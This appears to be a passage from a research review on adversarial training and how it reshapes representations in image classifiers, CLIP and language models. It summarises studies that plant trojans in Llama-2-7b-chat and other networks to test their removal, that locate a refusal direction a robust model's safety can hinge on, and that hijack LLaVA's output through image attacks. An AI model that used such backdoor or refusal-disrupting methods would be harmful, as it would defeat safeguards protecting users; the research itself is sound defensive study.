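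Tramèr also proves the converse: if a classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, one can detect attacks up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 could then guard against changes of up to 16/255. This lowers accuracy on clean images, because the detector also rejects every clean image whose label an attacker could have changed with a perturbation of up to $\varepsilon/2$. The robust ResNet-18 that Bai and colleagues used as a baseline labels 84.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but this detector would accept and correctly label at most 46.6% of them. The detector uses only the classifier's labels, so it doesn't need semantic structure in the representation.

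### Moving an image back to its class

A defender can try to repair a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) describes this repair, called purification, as altering an attacked image again so that its representation shifts back to the true class. The problem has no unique solution, because different clean images can lead to the same attacked image.

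One could repair an adversarial image by altering it until its representation reaches the nearest class mean in a robust network's penultimate layer. This can help only when that mean belongs to a different class from the one the network predicts. The defender doesn't know the true class, so if an attack has moved a cat image's representation past the midpoint between the cat and dog means, the repair moves it to the dog mean and reinforces the wrong label.

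Earlier layers may work better, since Su and colleagues could still identify many attacked images using class means from the early layers of standard networks. But an attacker who knew about the repair could target those layers too.

More recent work applies purification to other kinds of representation. *CLIPure* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. It purifies an image's representation instead of its pixels, using a caption that names no object. In its t-SNE plot of 30 CIFAR-10 images, the clean and attacked versions occupy separate regions. Such separation would also help detect attacks, but a t-SNE plot of 30 images is weak evidence for it.

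Defences that use randomness when classifying an image need especially careful testing. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* examines a 2025 method by Yagoda and colleagues that classifies images from the internal representations of an image generator. The method's robustness depended heavily on this randomness, and its accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged over many random runs.

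## Do the findings hold for language models and image-text models?

Researchers have tested only some of the findings on language models and image-text models. The best evidence comes from the image-text model CLIP. After adversarial training, its distances between images agree better with human judgements of how alike two pictures look, but hardly better, if at all, with judgements about categories. There is much less evidence on how adversarial training arranges concepts in language models, and the main study covers only refusal.

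### Why text needs a different kind of attack

Gradient methods such as PGD change an input in small steps, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. They don't work directly on text because a language model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers often change the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers the model looks up for them) or the activations in a deeper layer instead.

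Altered activations usually don't correspond to any actual text, so nobody can look at them and judge what they show. This makes the inversion experiments hard to repeat.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, brought the method to language models with billions of parameters. Others had already used it on image classifiers and small language models. Call the layers up to a chosen point $f$ and the remaining layers $g$. The objective is

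$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

which differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where $\delta_i$ is added. The training loop has four steps:

1. Run a batch of unaltered inputs through $f$ and record the activations.
2. Use PGD to find the worst change to those activations within the budget.
3. Clip the changed activations to the range that the unaltered ones cover in this batch.
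4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss with the change in place, then take a new batch.

Casper and colleagues want to fix failures that nobody has found yet, not to stop attackers who can edit activations. They argue that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so an attack on those layers may trigger a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause it.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary adversarial training (on embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. They first trained eight trojans into each network, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the network further on clean data and checked whether the trojans faded and whether the network resisted new kinds of attack.

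| Task and network | Layer changed | Result compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Last layer before pooling | Much better on 18 new attacks and on trojans with a patch as trigger, about equal on trojans with a natural feature as trigger |
| Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | About 1% better on human-written attacks and on trojans |
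| Text generation, Llama-2-7b-chat | 4 of 32 | Equal or better at unlearning undesirable text; better at removing trojans with one dataset, worse with the other |

So the large gains are all on images. For text generation, all three kinds of training sometimes made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

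Casper and colleagues measured behaviour, not geometry, and the geometry is hard to predict from the training objective. In the ResNet-50, only pooling and the readout come after the perturbed layer, so the training should push each image's representation away from the class boundaries. But the network could also do this by making all its activations larger, which would reduce the effect of a fixed-size perturbation without changing how the classes are arranged. They say that the size of the perturbation is difficult to interpret. They tried scaling it to each neuron's usual range and saw no clear difference in the results.

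### How it changes the representation of refusal

Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely encodes its learned refusal of harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how adversarial training affects that direction by comparing three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: the original with its standard safety training, one with adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training at layer 4.

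They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 14 of 32. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_i h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_i h(\text{harmless}_i)$$

This is the difference between two class means, with "harmful" and "harmless" as the classes.

Because an average doesn't show how much the individual pairs agree, Abbas and colleagues also computed the difference $h(\text{harmful}_i) - h(\text{harmless}_i)$ for each pair and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of these differences. The $j$-th component's share is $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is its singular value. The first component would account for 100% if all 100 differences were the same vector, and each component would account for 1% if the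 differences were equally long and at right angles to each other.

| Version | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training concentrates the representation of refusal, although they had expected the training to disperse it. They also found that the refusal direction from the model trained this way influenced refusal in all three versions of the model more than the original model's direction did. They take this to mean that the training produces a more complete representation of refusal, but also a weakness, because a behaviour that depends on a well-defined direction is easier to disrupt.

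The first component grew by about five points and the second by about fifteen, so most of the change comes from the second direction becoming more important. The representation is more compact overall but less dominated by a single direction than before.

It's also unclear whether the second component is related to refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and the pairs weren't matched by topic, so they also differ in subject and style. Comparing pairs of harmless instructions from the two datasets would show how much of the second component remains when there is nothing to refuse. The study covers one model, apparently with one training run per version.

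The result doesn't look much like neural collapse. If all harmful instructions had shrunk to one point and all harmless ones to another, every difference between a harmful and a harmless instruction would be the same, and the first component would account for everything. Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations of four other layers in two dimensions, and the two kinds of instruction looked less separate after latent adversarial training. These plots are weak evidence, but they show no sign of tighter clusters.

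Adversarial training on the embeddings, the closest equivalent of adversarial training on pixels, changed the shares only slightly. This doesn't show that adversarial training has little effect on language models, because a perturbation budget in embeddings can't be matched to one in pixels. In Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment, which also attacked the embeddings, the robust copy had fewer active features, which fits the superposition account.

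There is a little evidence on whether language models represent text with the same meaning in the same way. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the concepts that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model's activations by roughly 30%. The autoencoder may have caused this drop, since deliberate attacks in the same study changed its output but left the concepts in the model's own activations largely intact. Attackers also adapt to detectors that use a language model's activations.

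### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation $\phi(x)$ with the representations of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Their representations serve as the readout weights, so CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't trained to recognise.

One way to make it robust, called TeCoA, is ordinary adversarial training with the ImageNet class names as captions. This can distort the representations of images that belong to none of those classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without labels, called FARE. It starts from the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and minimises

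$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The representation of an attacked image should match the original encoder's representation of the clean image. This objective trains the network directly for low displacement, which is only a by-product of ordinary adversarial training.

FARE also aims to keep clean images arranged as they were in CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a representation moves by a distance $D$, its cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most $2D/\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2$. For a representation of length 10 that moves by 1, the cosine changes by at most 0.2. Related classes that lie close together in a FARE encoder may therefore have already been close in CLIP.

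Versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, a vision transformer, were trained on ImageNet for two epochs with 10 steps of PGD. The table shows average accuracy on 13 other datasets for the versions trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack budget 2/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

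Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy here too, but unevenly. With FARE, accuracy rose slightly on the broad object categories of CalTech (from 83.3% to 84.7%) but fell from 77.9% to 63.8% on models of car and from 79.2% to 58.1% on kinds of flower. These results fit the idea that adversarial training removes mainly fine distinctions, but the kind of image evidently matters too. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10, whose classes are broad, and only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes in larger pictures.

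Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP to encode the images. Schlarmann and colleagues put the robust encoders into one of these systems, LLaVA, without retraining the rest. With the original encoder, attacks with a budget of 4/255 made LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts. With either robust encoder trained at that budget, no attempt succeeded, which shows that stable image representations can protect a language model that uses them.

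### Do robust encoders judge similarity as people do?

If distance in a robust representation reflects content, it should predict which pictures people find alike. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), using two collections of human judgements. In both, people saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more like it. The encoder agrees with them if the image they chose is the one whose representation has the higher cosine similarity to that of the reference. Random guessing would agree with people half the time.

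NIGHTS contains synthetic pictures that vary in pose, perspective, colour, number of items and shape, while BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with distortions such as blur. Croce and colleagues also tested DINO and DINOv2, two image encoders trained without labels or captions. TeCoA needs captions, so these two have only FARE versions. All the robust encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage agreement with people.

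| Encoder | NIGHTS: standard | NIGHTS: FARE | NIGHTS: TeCoA | BAPPS: standard | BAPPS: FARE | BAPPS: TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | – | 71.5 | 74.4 | – |
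| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 85.7 | 88.4 | – | 67.2 | 73.5 | – |

Every robust version does better than its standard counterpart, both in transformers and in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The gain for DINO on NIGHTS is small, but the pattern is more consistent than most results on this subject. The gains are also unusual because adversarial training seldom improves results on clean images, and it made these same CLIP encoders worse at classifying them.

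Two more epochs on ImageNet, without the attacks, might explain the gain for TeCoA, which uses the ImageNet labels. They can't explain it for FARE, because without a perturbation the original encoder already has a loss of zero, so training wouldn't change it. It's less clear that the perturbations have to be worst-case ones. Training a FARE encoder with random noise of the same size would help test this.

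Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and leaves features that correlate with "higher order semantic concepts". Their results on a third collection, THINGS, count against the link to semantic concepts. The task is to pick the odd one out of three images that vary in category, which is much closer to what people usually mean by semantic similarity. The standard CLIP ConvNeXt-B agreed with people on 50.7% of triplets, the FARE version on 51.2% and the TeCoA version on 48.1%, where guessing would give about 33%. Adversarial training therefore did little to improve judgements of category, although it improved judgements of appearance.

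Standard encoders can also match robust ones after fine-tuning. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on NIGHTS without attacks, using small updates throughout the network, the standard ConvNeXt-B encoder scored 95.4% and the robust ones at most 95.3%. When they froze the encoders and trained only a small network on top, the robust ones still scored higher. Standard encoders seem to contain much of the information needed to judge similarity as people do, but in a form that the distances between their representations don't reflect well.

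Distances between the robust models' representations are much harder to manipulate. Under an attack of 4/255 on the reference image, the standard ConvNeXt-B matched human judgements on 0.0% of NIGHTS, and the TeCoA version matched them on 81.9%. Croce and colleagues also ran a feature-matching attack with a budget of 8/255, which pulled photographs of guns towards the representations of animals and everyday objects. After the attack, the nearest stored image was still of a gun for 9.9% of the photographs with standard CLIP and 92.4% with FARE. Inversion also works with FARE. Images reconstructed from its encoder had a cosine similarity to their originals of 0.43, measured with standard DINO, compared with 0.07 for images reconstructed from standard CLIP.

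A robust distance can be worse for some tasks. When the task was to find other pictures of the same Paris landmark, FARE lowered mean average precision on clean images from 74.6 to 64.1. Under attack, FARE scored 58.6 and standard CLIP scored 2.4.

The four people who developed FARE also wrote the study of human judgements, so a replication by another group would be worth having.

### Recent work on clustering in transformers

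Some studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to comparing semantic clusters before and after adversarial training. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) attacked images from 15 datasets with a budget of 8/255 and measured how well clustering methods still grouped them. Methods that also use language generally grouped the attacked images better than other methods, but the attack didn't reliably lower their scores by less. Because the study compares clustering methods, it doesn't show what adversarial training would do to the groups.

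*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer before and after fine-tuning. It used sparse autoencoders to measure how much an image's features change when the image is damaged, and the results were nearly identical for the two versions. The paper suggests that the gain in robustness may have little to do with fundamental changes in the representation. However, the training seems to have used blurred and noisy images instead of worst-case attacks, and in other experiments the two had quite different effects on representations.

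*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few learned tokens to DINOv2's input. Under attack, the model's features then stay much closer to those of the clean image, so keeping displacement low apparently doesn't require retraining the whole network. None of the three studies measures whether related classes move closer together.

### Which findings have been tested?

The table covers the studies in this section and Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment. A dash means that none of them tested the finding.

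| Finding in robust image classifiers | Language models | CLIP and similar encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations imply similar appearance | Does not apply directly | Supported by human judgements and inversion |
| Related classes lie closer together | – | Only indirectly, through the odd-one-out task, with little change |
| Each class of training inputs forms one tight cluster | Only indirectly, for refusal, with no sign of it | – |
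| Attacks move representations less | – | Supported, but FARE trains for it directly |
| Fewer features in use | Supported by one experiment | – |

The gap in the second row would be easy to fill for CLIP because the robust encoders are public. One could compute the CIFAR-100 class means with the original, FARE and TeCoA encoders and compare the distances within and between the 20 superclasses.

Any hierarchy of classes in the TeCoA encoder could come from language rather than from adversarial training. TeCoA pulls each image's representation towards that of a fixed caption, and the captions for "cat" and "dog" may already be closer to each other than to the caption for "truck". Repeating the fine-tuning without attacks would show how much adversarial training adds to the hierarchy.
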